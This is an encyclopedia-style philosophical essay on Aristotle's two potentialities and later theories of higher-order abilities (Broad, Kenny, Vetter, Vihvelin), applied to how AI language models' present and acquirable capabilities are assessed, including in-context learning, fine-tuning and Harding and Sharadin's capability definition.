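# Potentiality and the ability to acquire abilities in AI systems

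## Aristotle's two potentialities and how an AI system fits them

For Aristotle (384–322 BC), potentiality is a thing's capacity to do something, undergo something or become something it is not yet. Actuality is the exercise of that capacity, or its completed result. He noticed that the word "potential" covers two different conditions. A child who has never seen an alphabet can read in the sense that she is able to learn, while a literate adult who is asleep can read in the sense that she has already learned.

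The distinction has a new use in the study of artificial intelligence. A language model is a program that developers fit to a very large body of text so that it can continue and answer text. It often lacks skills that it could gain from a few pages of instructions, more training or connected software. People who assess these systems disagree over whether such skills should count when they judge what a system can do and how dangerous it is. Part of that disagreement is about the word "can", and Aristotle's texts on it are still among the most careful.

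### Three ways to be a knower

Aristotle draws the distinction in *On the Soul* (Book II, chapter 5), while discussing perception. He asks why the senses produce no sensation without an outside object. He answers that a power of sense is like fuel, which needs something already burning to light it. Sense without an object is therefore only potential. He then uses the example of knowledge to show that "potential" has more than one meaning.

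Aristotle observes that we call people knowers in three ways. An unschooled human being is a knower because human beings are the kind of creature that has knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower because he can use that knowledge whenever he wishes, as long as nothing external prevents him. Someone who is currently recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. "Grammar" is a slightly misleading translation because the Greek word then meant the ability to read and write, as Burnyeat (2002) explains in *De Anima II 5*, a close study of this chapter.

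The unschooled person and the idle reader are both potential knowers, but Aristotle distinguishes them by what each needs in order to progress. The unschooled person has to learn, which means passing repeatedly out of a contrary state under instruction, while the reader only has to begin reading. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to call a builder "altered" when he uses his skill to build a house, and that whatever brings a knower to use his knowledge should not be called teaching. He compares the two kinds of potentiality to saying of a boy, and of an adult, that he may become a general, which means something different in each case. He adds that the two stages have no separate names.

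Later tradition supplied the names. Modern philosophers, who talk about abilities where Aristotle talked about potentiality, added a second set.

| Condition | Traditional name | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read, but is able to learn | First potentiality | Second-order ability |
| Can read, is not reading | Second potentiality, also called first actuality | Ordinary, first-order ability |
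| Is reading | Second actuality | Exercise of the ability |

The traditional and modern numberings run in opposite directions. In the traditional numbering, the stage furthest from using an ability comes first. In the modern numbering, an ability such as reading is first-order, and the ability to acquire it is second-order. Aristotle's *first* potentiality is therefore a *second*-order ability. Of the traditional labels, only "first actuality" is Aristotle's own, as Burnyeat notes. Aristotle uses it in an earlier chapter to help define the soul.

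Perception differs from knowledge in how it is acquired and exercised. Animals are born with their senses already at second potentiality, because they gain through development before birth what a reader gains through teaching. A person can think about what he knows when he wishes, but he can see only when there is something to see. Aristotle explains this second difference by saying that we perceive individual things, which are outside us, while we know universals, which are "in a sense within the soul".

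### How remote a potentiality can be

*On the Soul* says little about how to tell whether something is in the first condition. Aristotle takes up that question in the *Metaphysics*, where he argues against both people who allow too little potentiality and people who allow too much.

In *Metaphysics* Book IX, Aristotle reports that the Megarians, a rival school, held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. Aristotle replies that a builder would then lose his art whenever he put down his tools, without forgetting anything, and regain it when he resumed work, without learning anything. Nothing would be hot or sweet unless somebody were sensing it, people would go blind many times a day, and anyone sitting would sit forever, having no power to stand up. The examples of the builder and the blind man defend idle skill, which is Aristotle's second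 potentiality. Even someone with a very strict view of AI capability can accept this kind of potentiality in a chess program, which can play chess while nobody is running it. The argument about sitting applies more broadly, because on the Megarian view nothing that does not yet exist could ever come into being.

Aristotle avoids the opposite extreme by defining a thing as having a potentiality if nothing impossible follows from supposing it realised. This definition excludes measuring the diagonal of a square by its side, but on its own it is still very broad. Aristotle narrows it in two later chapters.

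In chapter 5, Aristotle says that what is capable is "capable of something at some time and in some way", and that further qualifications belong in the definition. He sees no need to add "if nothing external hinders", because a properly specified power already includes the circumstances in which it works. He says that an agent has such a power when the thing it acts on is present and in a suitable state, and that otherwise it will not be able to act. Read strictly, this means a builder without bricks is unable to build. Most modern writers would say that the builder still has the ability but lacks the opportunity, meaning the outside conditions for using it.

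In chapter 7, Aristotle considers how close a thing must be to becoming something else to count as potentially that thing. He says that earth is not potentially a man, and perhaps even seed is not, since it must still enter something else and change. Materials are potentially a house when nothing in them prevents it and nothing needs to be added, removed or changed first. Thomas Aquinas, whose medieval commentary accompanies the text, says that clay and trees are not potentially a house, but bricks and prepared timber are. Menn, in *The Aim and the Argument of Aristotle's Metaphysics*, concludes that being potentially something is not transitive. Earth is potentially bronze, and bronze is potentially a statue, but earth is not potentially a statue, because no sculptor can start on it until something else has turned it into bronze.

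This probably does not rule out the unschooled child, even though he has to change before he can read. Aristotle's leading example is a patient whom medicine can cure, and being cured is a change. He excludes only cases that need a *preliminary* change, made by some other cause, before the doctor, sculptor or teacher can begin. A child of six is ready for a teacher in this sense. The newborn is a harder case, because on Burnyeat's reading of *On the Soul* every human being is a potential knower from birth, yet nobody can teach a newborn to read. It is not obvious that the two works agree about newborns.

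Some powers are innate, like the senses. Others are acquired by practice, like flute-playing, or by learning, like the arts, and these require previous exercise. Sophists objected that if a person learns the harp by playing it, someone who lacks the art is already doing what the art consists in, which seems impossible. Aristotle answers in chapter 8 that whatever is coming to be has partly come to be already, so the learner must have some part of what he is learning. For example, a pupil halfway through the alphabet has second potentiality for some letters and first potentiality for the rest, and the question of whether he can read has no clear answer until later. Aristotle adds that something actual always comes first, as when a musician learns from a musician.

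### Whether learning is a change like any other

Scholars dispute how Aristotle classifies the step from ignorance to knowledge. An ordinary alteration replaces a quality with its contrary, as when a cold thing becomes warm. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle first describes the learner as altered from a contrary state. A few lines later, he proposes that learning either is not a case of being acted upon or is a special kind of alteration, towards a thing's settled dispositions and nature.

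Burnyeat accepts both descriptions of learning. As a departure from ignorance, learning destroys the ignorance. As a passage from being able to know to knowing, it develops a capacity the learner already had and leaves it intact. If the capacity to learn is part of human nature and learning used it up, then "it would be death to gain knowledge". Bowin (2011), in *Aristotle on Various Types of Alteration in De Anima II 5*, rejects the first description. He holds that gaining knowledge is the acquisition of a natural disposition and never an ordinary alteration. Aristotle's phrase about a contrary state is awkward for this reading, so Bowin (2012), in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, distinguishes false opinion from the mere lack of knowledge and counts only false opinion as the contrary of knowledge. A learner may alternate between true and false opinions while acquiring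 knowledge, but this alternation is not the acquisition itself.

Bowin's reading has the advantage of giving learning one classification where Burnyeat needs two, though it leans on an ancient commentator, Philoponus, for the distinction that makes it work. For present purposes the common ground is more useful. Both hold that the ability to learn survives being used. Both also treat knowledge as a disposition, and Burnyeat stresses that it is a firmly fixed one, unlike the warmth of a warm thing, which one expects to fade. (Bowin cautions that Aristotle's vocabulary for lasting and passing states is less consistent than this suggests.)

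### A model that cannot read a rare language

Applying the scheme to an AI system requires a few terms. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A *prompt* is the text that a user or another program sends to the model. The *context* is all the input available to the model when it produces its next output, including the prompt, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights of a trained model by training it further on selected material. A *tool* is outside software, such as a search engine, that the model can use by writing a request. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop, choosing a step towards a goal, receiving the result and choosing again. The *harness* is the surrounding program that runs this loop, sends requests to the tools and adds the results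 to the context.

A model might be trained on nothing in a particular language with a few hundred speakers. Given a sentence in that language, it would guess badly. Its present competence, meaning what it can reliably do now with its weights and equipment fixed, does not include reading the language. There are still at least three ways it might become able to read it.

Fine-tuning fits Aristotle's account best. The developer trains the model on texts in the language, which changes its weights. Afterwards the model can translate in any conversation without help, and it keeps this skill when nobody is using it. This is fairly similar to the passage from first to second potentiality, with each later translation as an exercise of the skill. The harp puzzle also has a counterpart, because the model learns the language by working with it. In training, it typically predicts the next piece of each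 text, at first poorly and then better, and the texts come from people who already knew the language.

Suppose instead that the model runs as an agent with a search tool and looks for a grammar of the language. It already knows how to search, so it is at second potentiality for searching. It is still at first potentiality for reading the language, but may acquire that skill by searching. Success also depends on conditions outside the model: a working connection, a harness that permits the search, and a grammar that a linguist has written and put online.

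The third way is for a user to paste a grammar and a word list into the prompt. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with a real grammar book. If it works, a model that could not read the language before the paste can read it afterward. The model seems to have gone from first potentiality to second, yet its weights have not changed. Improvement through material in the input, without any change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*, but calling it learning does not settle whether anything has learned.

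Whether an ability has been acquired depends on the *bearer*, the thing said to have the ability. If the bearer is the weights alone, nothing has been acquired, because they already had the ability to read the language with the help of a grammar and lacked only the grammar, much as a sighted man in an empty dark room lacks only light and something to look at. If the bearer is the model together with its context, there is a new ability, because that combination can do something the model with an empty context could not.

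Aristotle's texts support both readings here. A pupil stays literate after leaving the teacher, but the model returns to its earlier state once the context is cleared, so the grammar looks more like an object of sight than a lesson. But an object of sight is a single thing, and seeing it doesn't equip anyone to see others. The grammar is general enough that the model can use it to work through sentences no one has shown it, and Aristotle reserves that kind of generality for knowledge. His scheme sorts cases well enough once the bearer of the potentiality is fixed, but it offers little help in choosing the bearer. He didn't need such help, because people keep their learning with them, and no one can copy a person, empty his memory and start him again.

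A smaller misfit is that Aristotle's reader reads when he wishes, while the model answers when it receives a prompt. In that respect, even the fine-tuned model, which has the language in its weights, is closer to a sense, which needs an object to act on it. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates powers that must act when agent and patient meet, as fire must heat, from rational powers, which can produce contrary results and so require desire or choice to decide between them. We can still ask what a model can do even if we doubt that it chooses anything, because for that question it seems enough that someone's request will trigger the skill.

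Aristotle's limit on remoteness is easier to apply to AI systems. Before training, the model was a network with random weights. That network could become a trained model, which could then learn the rare language from a grammar. But this does not make the random network potentially a reader of the language, any more than earth is potentially a statue, because a grammar is useless to the network until it has gone through a long training run. As Aristotle states it, however, the test depends on whether intermediate changes are needed, not on how long they take. A fine-tuning run therefore counts as a single step whether it takes an afternoon or half a year.

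### Whether an artefact can have potentiality

A more basic objection is that a model is an artefact. In the second book of the *Physics*, which Burnyeat cites for the definition, Aristotle defines nature as a principle of changing and resting, and he denies that artefacts have such a principle within themselves. *Metaphysics* Book XI likewise distinguishes the things a natural philosopher studies, which have a source of movement in themselves, from products, whose source of movement is in the producer. First potentiality, as Burnyeat reconstructs it, is grounded in a thing's nature and is a potentiality to become a fully developed thing of its kind. A child who learns to read becomes a more fully developed human being. It is hard to see what a language model becomes more fully by learning one language rather than another, or by learning arithmetic instead.

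The objection works against a literal transfer from *On the Soul*, but it does not show that artefacts have no potentiality. Bricks are potentially a house, and bronze potentially a statue, though a builder and a sculptor have to do the work. Aristotle's test in such cases is whether the result comes about when the craftsman wishes it and nothing external prevents it. Menn points out that some natural things also lack an inner source of change. Air is potentially fire, since fire can heat it into fire, but air left to itself would stay air. Both kinds of case require something in the material that makes it ready for the agent's work.

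A model can meet that condition, and its potentiality to read the rare language is then the kind that bricks have. It exists relative to an agent who has the means to bring the result about, such as a developer with a stock of texts or a user with a grammar. This kind of potentiality does not involve fulfilment, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the model is tending towards the language or would be incomplete without it.

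In Book IX, Aristotle describes nature as a source of change in a thing "inasmuch as it is the same". Aquinas's commentary on the book gives the case of a physician who cures himself. He cures as a physician and is cured as a patient, and the two are the same man only by coincidence. An agent that looked up its own grammar, or ran a fine-tuning job on its own weights, would be in the same position, so its source of change would not be a nature in Aristotle's sense. A model that trained itself would still be an artefact, but nobody else would have to do the training, and anyone assessing the system would want to know that.

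## Later accounts of the ability to acquire an ability

Later philosophers kept Aristotle's idea of a power to gain a power, but mostly stopped grounding it in natures. They also gave more attention to the inference from "she can acquire the ability to do this" to "she can do this". This inference is easy to make, and much of the argument over what AI systems can do depends on whether it is sound.

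### Iron that is not yet a magnet

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1887–1971) set out a theory of higher-order powers in the first volume of his *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy* (1933). He wrote about dispositions, the properties we describe by saying how a thing would behave in certain circumstances. Glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if someone struck it. In his example of a higher-order disposition, a magnet has a disposition to attract iron filings. Ordinary iron and copper bars do not, but the iron bar would acquire that disposition if someone put it inside a coil carrying a strong electric current. The iron bar therefore has a second-order disposition, which the copper bar lacks, and it manifests this disposition by gaining a first-order one.

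An object can lose a first-order disposition but keep the second-order disposition to acquire it. Strong heat destroys an iron magnet's pull, but the bar can become a magnet again once it has cooled. As with the bricks that are potentially a house, this does not depend on what the iron is for.

The series can extend beyond two levels. Tomas (1951), in *Broad on "Supreme Dispositions"*, gives the example of making silk from coal tar, which takes many chemical steps. If there are *n* steps, the first-order dispositions of silk are dispositions of order *n* + 1 in coal tar. Aristotle's limit on remoteness would have ended the series much sooner, but Broad's scheme admits such cases and uses the order of the disposition to record how remote they are. The order is at best a rough guide, because it counts steps without measuring their difficulty, and ten easy steps may take less work than one difficult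 step.

Broad placed what he called supreme dispositions at the top of the series. His meaning is not entirely clear. Tomas notes that the phrase sometimes seems to refer to the defining characteristics of any substance, and at other times possibly only to those of simple substances.

### Mind as a capacity for capacities

In *Fourth Lecture. The Origin of the Soul*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny uses the same structure to define the mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, by which he means abilities to operate with symbols. Knowing English is already an ability, which a person exercises by speaking, reading and understanding it. Having a mind is the capacity to acquire such abilities, so Kenny can say that babies have minds although they do nothing intellectual yet.

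Kenny's account is close to Aristotle's, but Aristotle ascribed the capacity to learn to the unschooled man because he was human, whereas Kenny allows that a recognisably human body may, through some innate defect, be incapable of any intellectual activity. The capacity therefore belongs to individuals, and membership of a kind is only evidence for it. Kenny mentions Washoe and Sarah, chimpanzees whom researchers had taught to use signs and tokens. Because we doubt whether they are using language, we doubt whether they have acquired an intellectual ability, and so whether they have the capacity to acquire one. Successful learning would show that they do. For an individual that has not learned yet, the evidence has to come from others like it, or from related things it has already learned.

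In a lecture from the early 1970s, Kenny denied that computers have minds. He accepted that they operate with symbols in a sense, but he held that people give those symbols their meaning, and he amended his definition of mind to require that the symbol user's own activity make them symbols. This objection is about meaning and does not depend on any limit to what a machine could be trained to do, so someone who accepts it still has to find out which performances a given machine can acquire.

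Kenny's account of what any ability involves is more useful here. In a later paper, *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) calls the mind "a second-order ability" and distinguishes an ability from its possessor, its exercise and its vehicle. The vehicle is the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise the ability. For example, the vehicle of a car's ability to slow down is its brake mechanism. The earlier lecture uses the example of whisky, which has the power to intoxicate while it is in the bottle but exercises that power only after somebody drinks it. The vehicle of the power is the alcohol.

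Kenny thinks philosophers have repeatedly confused powers with their exercise or their vehicles. Hume reduced powers to their exercise when he called the distinction between the two frivolous. Descartes reduced powers to their vehicles when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. In the lecture, Kenny also describes the opposite mistake, treating a power as a thing in its own right that could pass from one owner to another. His example is the witch in an Andersen story who takes an old wife's gift of the gab and gives it to a water-butt.

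An ability and the ability to acquire it can have different vehicles. An iron bar can become a magnet because it contains many tiny magnetic regions, and a magnet can attract filings because enough of those regions point the same way. Magnetising the bar lines up the regions, which creates the vehicle of the new disposition from parts the bar already had. Kenny's distinction also bears on which thing has an AI system's abilities. He holds that the human being, not the brain, possesses human mental abilities, and that the brain is their vehicle. By analogy, one could regard a model's weights as the vehicle of an ability that the whole running system possesses, though Kenny's argument does not require this extension.

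### The tennis player without a racquet

The philosophical literature on ability also distinguishes general from specific abilities, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the difference with tennis. A trained player miles from any court, with no racquet or ball, has the *general ability* to serve. A trained player standing at the service line with a racquet, a ball and everything else needed also has the *specific ability* to serve.

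A complete beginner at the service line with the same equipment still can't serve. She lacks the general ability to serve, and therefore the specific ability too. The unequipped expert lacks only an opportunity, so she can serve as soon as someone gives her a racquet and takes her to a court. The beginner needs lessons and practice. She keeps what she learns after the lessons end, whereas the expert is back where she started if the racquet is taken away.

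The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kadri Vihvelin with a distinction between narrow and wide abilities, which gives a sharper test. *Narrow* abilities depend only on an agent's internal constitution, so exact internal duplicates have the same narrow abilities. *Wide* abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. An expert with a racquet could be an exact internal duplicate of an expert without one, but not of a beginner, because training has changed something inside the expert.

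An internal obstacle can also be something other than a lack of learning. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out that a drunk person loses the narrow ability to do a handstand but keeps the general ability. The obstacle is internal, but he doesn't need lessons to remove it. A person may therefore fail at a task because he never learned it, because he has no equipment, or because something is temporarily interfering with a skill he still has, and these failures can look alike from the outside.

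Success can also mislead, since the beginner might hit a perfect serve on her first swing. In one sense, agents can do whatever they actually do, so anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Alfred Mele, calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Philosophers disagree about how much control is needed. Present competence, as a standard for AI systems, is closer to intentional ability because it requires reliable performance, though it need not involve any intention.

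The distinction between general and specific abilities also applies to second-order abilities. A beginner with good coordination but no coach, court or free time has the general ability to learn to serve, but not the specific ability to learn it now. "She can learn" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "she can serve", because it leaves open whether she has what she needs to learn now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. In this sense, an iron bar has dispositions but no abilities. Speaking French is an ability, but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is typically not an action. Whether a language model has abilities in this sense depends on whether it is an agent, but the question of which powers it has now and which it could acquire arises either way.

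### From "can acquire" to "can"

Someone who has never held a violin but has good hearing, nimble fingers and patience can acquire the ability to play. That does not mean she can already play, and it would be unreasonable for a concert organiser whose soloist had fallen ill to put her on stage this evening.

The inference also fails in cases that involve no learning. Koslicki reports an example in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism* from Barbara Vetter's book *Potentiality* (2015). Liquid water can freeze, and ice can break, so liquid water has the potentiality to acquire the potentiality to break, but a hammer cannot break it while it is liquid.

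Some abilities exclude each other, which is another reason not to infer that someone who can acquire an ability already has it. A slight eighteen-year-old might be able to become a professional jockey, or to gain a lot of weight and become a sumo wrestler. He can acquire either ability but can't have both at once, because each requires a body unfit for the other. Yet if being able to acquire an ability amounted to having it, he would already have both.

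Vetter accepts that the would-be violinist cannot play. *Potentiality, modality, and time* (Wang 2020) recounts the book's example, in which Vetter herself lacks the ability to play the violin but has the ability to learn. Vetter calls this an *iterated potentiality*, a potentiality to acquire a potentiality. Her theory is unusual because iterated potentialities count in full towards what is possible, which is a separate question from whether she can play.

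Her aim is to explain possibility through the powers of actual things. A rival theory, David Lewis's, says that something is possible if it happens in some possible world, where possible worlds are as real and concrete as our own. Vetter would rather say that a vase's breaking is possible because the vase is fragile. The difficulty is that many possibilities do not correspond to any power that a thing has ready for use. It is possible that Vetter plays the violin, though neither she nor anyone else now has the power to produce her playing in one step. The theory therefore has to reach further. Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Ch. 6 Possibility*, a reading-group handout on the book, gives the definition in symbols. In words it comes to this:

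- An object has a one-step potentiality for *p* if it has a potentiality for *p* to be the case.
- It has an (*n* + 1)-step potentiality for *p* if it has a potentiality for something to have an *n*-step potentiality for *p*.
- It has an iterated potentiality for *p* if it has an *n*-step potentiality for *p*, for some number *n*.
- It is possible that *p* if something has an iterated potentiality for *p*.

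It follows that whatever could become possible is already possible. Suppose an object has an *n*-step potentiality for there to be something with an *m*-step potentiality for *p*. By repeated use of the second clause, that object has an (*n* + *m*)-step potentiality for *p*, so *p* is possible by the last clause. Many logicians accept this principle for possibility in the broadest sense, but the violin example shows that being able to acquire an ability does not entail already having it.

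Iterated potentialities let the account cover considerably more possibilities. Wang discusses Vetter's treatment of the claim that humans might have had three legs. No human ever had the power to make the species three-legged, so Vetter looks to pre-human ancestors, who had an iterated potentiality to have human offspring. If they also had an iterated potentiality to have three-legged human offspring, the possibility is grounded in things that really existed.

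The definition is this broad because it leaves out most of what we convey when we say that someone has an ability. It requires only that something have the potentiality, in some number of steps. In Vetter's words, which the handout quotes, a possibility is a potentiality "somewhere or other in the world, no matter where". Wang explains that a violin teacher also has an iterated potentiality for Vetter to play, because the teacher can enter into a joint potentiality with Vetter for Vetter to learn. So we can't even infer from the possibility of Vetter's playing that the relevant power is hers. When we say that she is able to play, we mean that she has the power and needs no lessons first. Her iterated potentiality makes her playing possible, but it does not become a one-step potentiality until she has learned.

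Vetter's theory of possibility also ignores how long it takes to acquire an ability. If learning takes years, the novice has no power to bring it about that she plays this evening. On Vetter's theory, her playing this evening is still possible, because past potentialities count too and she could have started lessons ten years ago, but that kind of possibility doesn't help the organiser who needs a performer tonight.

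Vetter holds that potentialities come in degrees. Wang gives the example of a champagne glass, a tumbler and a diamond, which all have the potentiality to break but to very different extents. Saying that breaking is possible also leaves out the degree, because it is true even of something that can break only with great difficulty. Knowing that an outcome is possible in this sense therefore gives almost no information about how likely it is or how soon it might happen.

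Potentialities can also disappear. Koslicki repeats Vetter's observation that a young person may have the potentiality to become a child prodigy and lose it later in life. Even if learning does not use up the capacity to learn, other things may destroy it. A claim that someone can acquire an ability therefore needs to specify a time, just like a claim that she has the ability.

Vetter's theory also helps somewhat in choosing the bearer of an ability, because it allows several objects to have a potentiality jointly. A key and a door, for example, have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door, and this gives the key an *extrinsic* potentiality to open that particular door. Similarly, a model's weights and a grammar of a rare language could have a joint potentiality to translate sentences of the language. The weights alone would then have an extrinsic potentiality that depends on the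 grammar. Both descriptions can be true, as long as the second is not taken to mean that the grammar is unnecessary.

Wang objects to her claim that potentialities can ground every possibility, arguing that some truths, such as that all squares must have straight sides, do not seem to depend on the powers of any past or present object. Even if this objection succeeds, it is still true that a novice can learn the violin and a desk cannot. Casini, in *Potentiality and Would Counterfactuals*, finds the notion of iterated potentiality itself unclear in places.

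### Learning in the course of trying

If acquirable abilities differ from present ones, a test that separates them would be useful. The best-known candidate is the *conditional analysis* of ability, which goes back to G. E. Moore (1912). On this analysis, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This explains how an agent can have a skill she isn't using, and it suggests testing for an ability by getting the agent to try. Philosophers have recently proposed a version for AI models, with a suitable substitute for trying.

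The analysis is wrong in both directions. An agent may have an ability and still fail when she tries. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter retells J. L. Austin's example of a capable golfer who misses a putt because a gust of wind blows the ball off line. An agent may also lack an ability even though she would succeed if she tried. Vetter and Jaster describe Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. If she tried, she would succeed, because she could try only if she were no longer in the coma. Vetter credits Keith Lehrer (1968) with the general point that someone may be unable even to try to do something, and would acquire the ability to do it together with the ability to try.

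Learning produces a failure of this second kind in which the agent is free to try. Suppose a woman who has never ridden a bicycle borrows one at noon. If she tried to ride it to the end of a lane, she would keep falling off and getting back on until late in the afternoon, when she would get the knack and reach the end. So it is true at noon that she would ride a bicycle if she tried, even though she cannot ride one yet. Trying would give her the ability, so her eventual success is no evidence that she had it at noon.

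C. B. Martin (1994) had found the same structure in dispositions generally. Vetter and Jaster explain his cases with an electrical wire. A live wire conducts electricity when something touches it. If a safety device cuts the power the moment anything touches the wire, the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call such a disposition *finkish*, meaning that the event that should trigger it would remove it. A reversed device would switch a dead wire on when something touches it. It would be a mistake to call this wire live just because it would conduct if touched. Lewis (1997) called this a finkish lack of a disposition. The novice on the bicycle is similar to the dead wire, with trying in place of touching.

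Lewis's repair was to require an inner basis for the ability. In the version that Vihvelin (2004) adapted for abilities, which Vetter quotes, an agent has an ability at a given time if she then has some intrinsic property, or set of properties, B, that together with her trying would cause her to do the thing, provided she kept B until some later time. Her trying and her having B must be a complete cause as far as her own properties are concerned, so outside circumstances may contribute, but no further property of hers may be needed. In Kenny's terms, B is the vehicle of the ability, and it must exist before the attempt and last through it.

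The revised analysis classifies both wires correctly, if being live is a state of the wire itself. The live wire with the safety device has a suitable B, its live state. If it kept that state when touched, it would conduct, so it has the disposition even though the device would stop it from conducting. The dead wire has no such B, because it would conduct only after the device had changed it, and it did not have the new state when the test began.

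The case of Betty, who is in a coma, is harder. Vetter and Jaster, following Vihvelin, distinguish two ways the coma might work. It might disable the mechanism that moves Betty's arm when she tries to move it, in which case B is absent and she has lost the disposition. Or it might leave the mechanism intact and only prevent her from trying. B is then present, and the repaired analysis seems to imply that she can raise her arm. Vihvelin answers that in some contexts we would say she can, and that in others we would deny it because she lacks further dispositions, such as those involved in choosing for reasons. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma could block those dispositions in the same way. They conclude that an ability, in at least one important sense, requires more than a mechanism that would respond to the right input, because the agent must also be able to initiate the action.

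The novice is another test of the repair. At noon she lacks the trained sense of balance that keeps a cyclist upright, so that cannot be B. Her untrained balance cannot be B either, because if it stayed the same she would keep falling all afternoon. But she also has a capacity to learn, which has some basis in her nervous system. That basis is there at noon and lasts all day, and together with an afternoon of trying, it leads to her riding down the lane.

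Vihvelin's formula can exclude this candidate because it requires a complete cause. When the novice finally rides, she relies on her newly trained balance, which is a property of hers that was not part of B. Someone who wanted to count learning could reply that B and her trying wholly produced the new balance, so nothing about her has been left out. This reply is not available for the dead wire, because an outside device produces the change there. The repair is therefore more clearly successful with abilities that something else would give the agent than with those she would produce in herself.

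The formula requires only that the result come "some time" after the attempt, so whether the novice counts as able to ride at noon depends on how long that interval may be. If it has to be a few seconds, no B gives her the ability at noon. If it may be the whole afternoon, her capacity to learn becomes a serious candidate for B. The answer also depends on how the task is described. At noon she may well be able to "reach the end of the lane on a bicycle before dark", because that task leaves time for learning on the way. "Ride a bicycle", said of her at noon, normally describes a skill she would already have when she first got on.

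## The case for counting only present competence

The novice who borrows a bicycle at noon cannot ride it yet, even if she learns by evening. The *present-competence view* applies the same standard to AI systems. On this view, an assessor should say that a system has a capability, or poses a risk that depends on one, only if that capability is part of its present competence.

Unlike the Megarians, defenders of this view accept that a system can have a skill it is not using, so they need an account of competence that goes beyond a record of what the system has done. Harding and Sharadin offer a fairly exact one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, with language models as their running example. Defenders can use this account, although Harding and Sharadin present it as an analysis of capability and do not claim that people who assess risk should ignore what a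 model could acquire.

### Success when the model tries

To find out whether a model can do something, an assessor needs to set it many problems and look for a reliable rate of success, because one right answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks each piece of text at random, which could produce any answer that a language model gives.

Failure can also mislead. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may get them wrong in poor light, and a language model may fail only because of the wording of the request. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) studied a type of solution that language models seem to have learned but do not normally express. When explicitly asked for it, three models produced it in 80 to 87% of trials. There were only 90 of these trials, they were not preregistered, and the paper cautions that the method is a limited measure of capability.

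Harding and Sharadin count the wording of a request among a test's *background conditions*, the features that belong neither to the model nor to the problem. A simple definition would then be that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. They think most people in the field use something like this definition, and they find it too generous. The vase expert might have seen every vase in the test before and memorised the labels. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts fail.

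Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition adapted from the analysis of ability in terms of trying. They say that a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, without implying that the model has a will or intentions. In their version, a model can do X if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to.

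They also propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the assessor changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to always output 57, it will still answer 57 after 23 is replaced with 24, so it was not trying to add. If the prompt instead tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may give 57 by chance, but a harmless rewording is likely to change the answer, which would fail the test. The test does not require the answer to be right, so a model can try to add and get it wrong.

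The evaluation protocol puts these pieces together:

1. Decide how to measure the task, and generate many problems of that kind.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Under each set, turn every problem into an input and collect the outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Credit the model with the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on what remains. Otherwise, deny it.

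The definition requires only that *some* set of background conditions exists, while the protocol has the assessor try several. Success under one of them is good evidence of the capability, but if the model fails under all of them, somebody may still find a prompt that works. Step 4 can also leave very little to count. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a model that tries on only a narrow range of problems.

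The condition about trying makes the present-competence view stricter about dangerous skills than it might seem. Developers often train a model further on people's preferences between its outputs, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this makes the model less likely to try but does not affect whether it would succeed if it tried. A model that refuses to write hate speech is therefore still capable of writing it. They admit that a perfect version of this training would cause trouble for their definition, because a model that no prompt could induce to try might still satisfy the conditional, like the comatose woman who would raise her arm if she tried. One repair they mention is to require that some action practically open to the model would lead to X. For a model that produces only text, they measure how open an action is by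 the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it.

### Where the model ends

The definition also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters (weights), which determine a function that takes a list of text fragments and returns a score for every fragment that might come next. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, any filters, and the procedure that picks a fragment from the scores. They call this choice "largely conventional" and suggest, as a rule of thumb, counting a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) take up the scheme in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, which lists the parameters and version among a system's identity conditions and puts tools, spending limits and settings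 under its operational context.

On this scheme, abilities belong to the weights alone, and a grammar of a rare language in the prompt is only a background condition. A model that translates reliably with the grammar therefore had the ability before anyone added the grammar to the prompt. If the developer instead fine-tunes the model on texts in the language, the result is a second model with its own capabilities.

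It would be unfair to attribute the first half of this to Harding and Sharadin as a considered view. They discuss few-shot prompting, in which the user puts some solved examples before the problem, rather than a prompt that teaches a language. They say that few-shot prompting can be seen, "amongst other things", as getting the model to try the right task, so they allow that the examples may do more than this. They contrast it with prompts that get a model to write out its reasoning, which they think raise the chance of success when the model is already trying.

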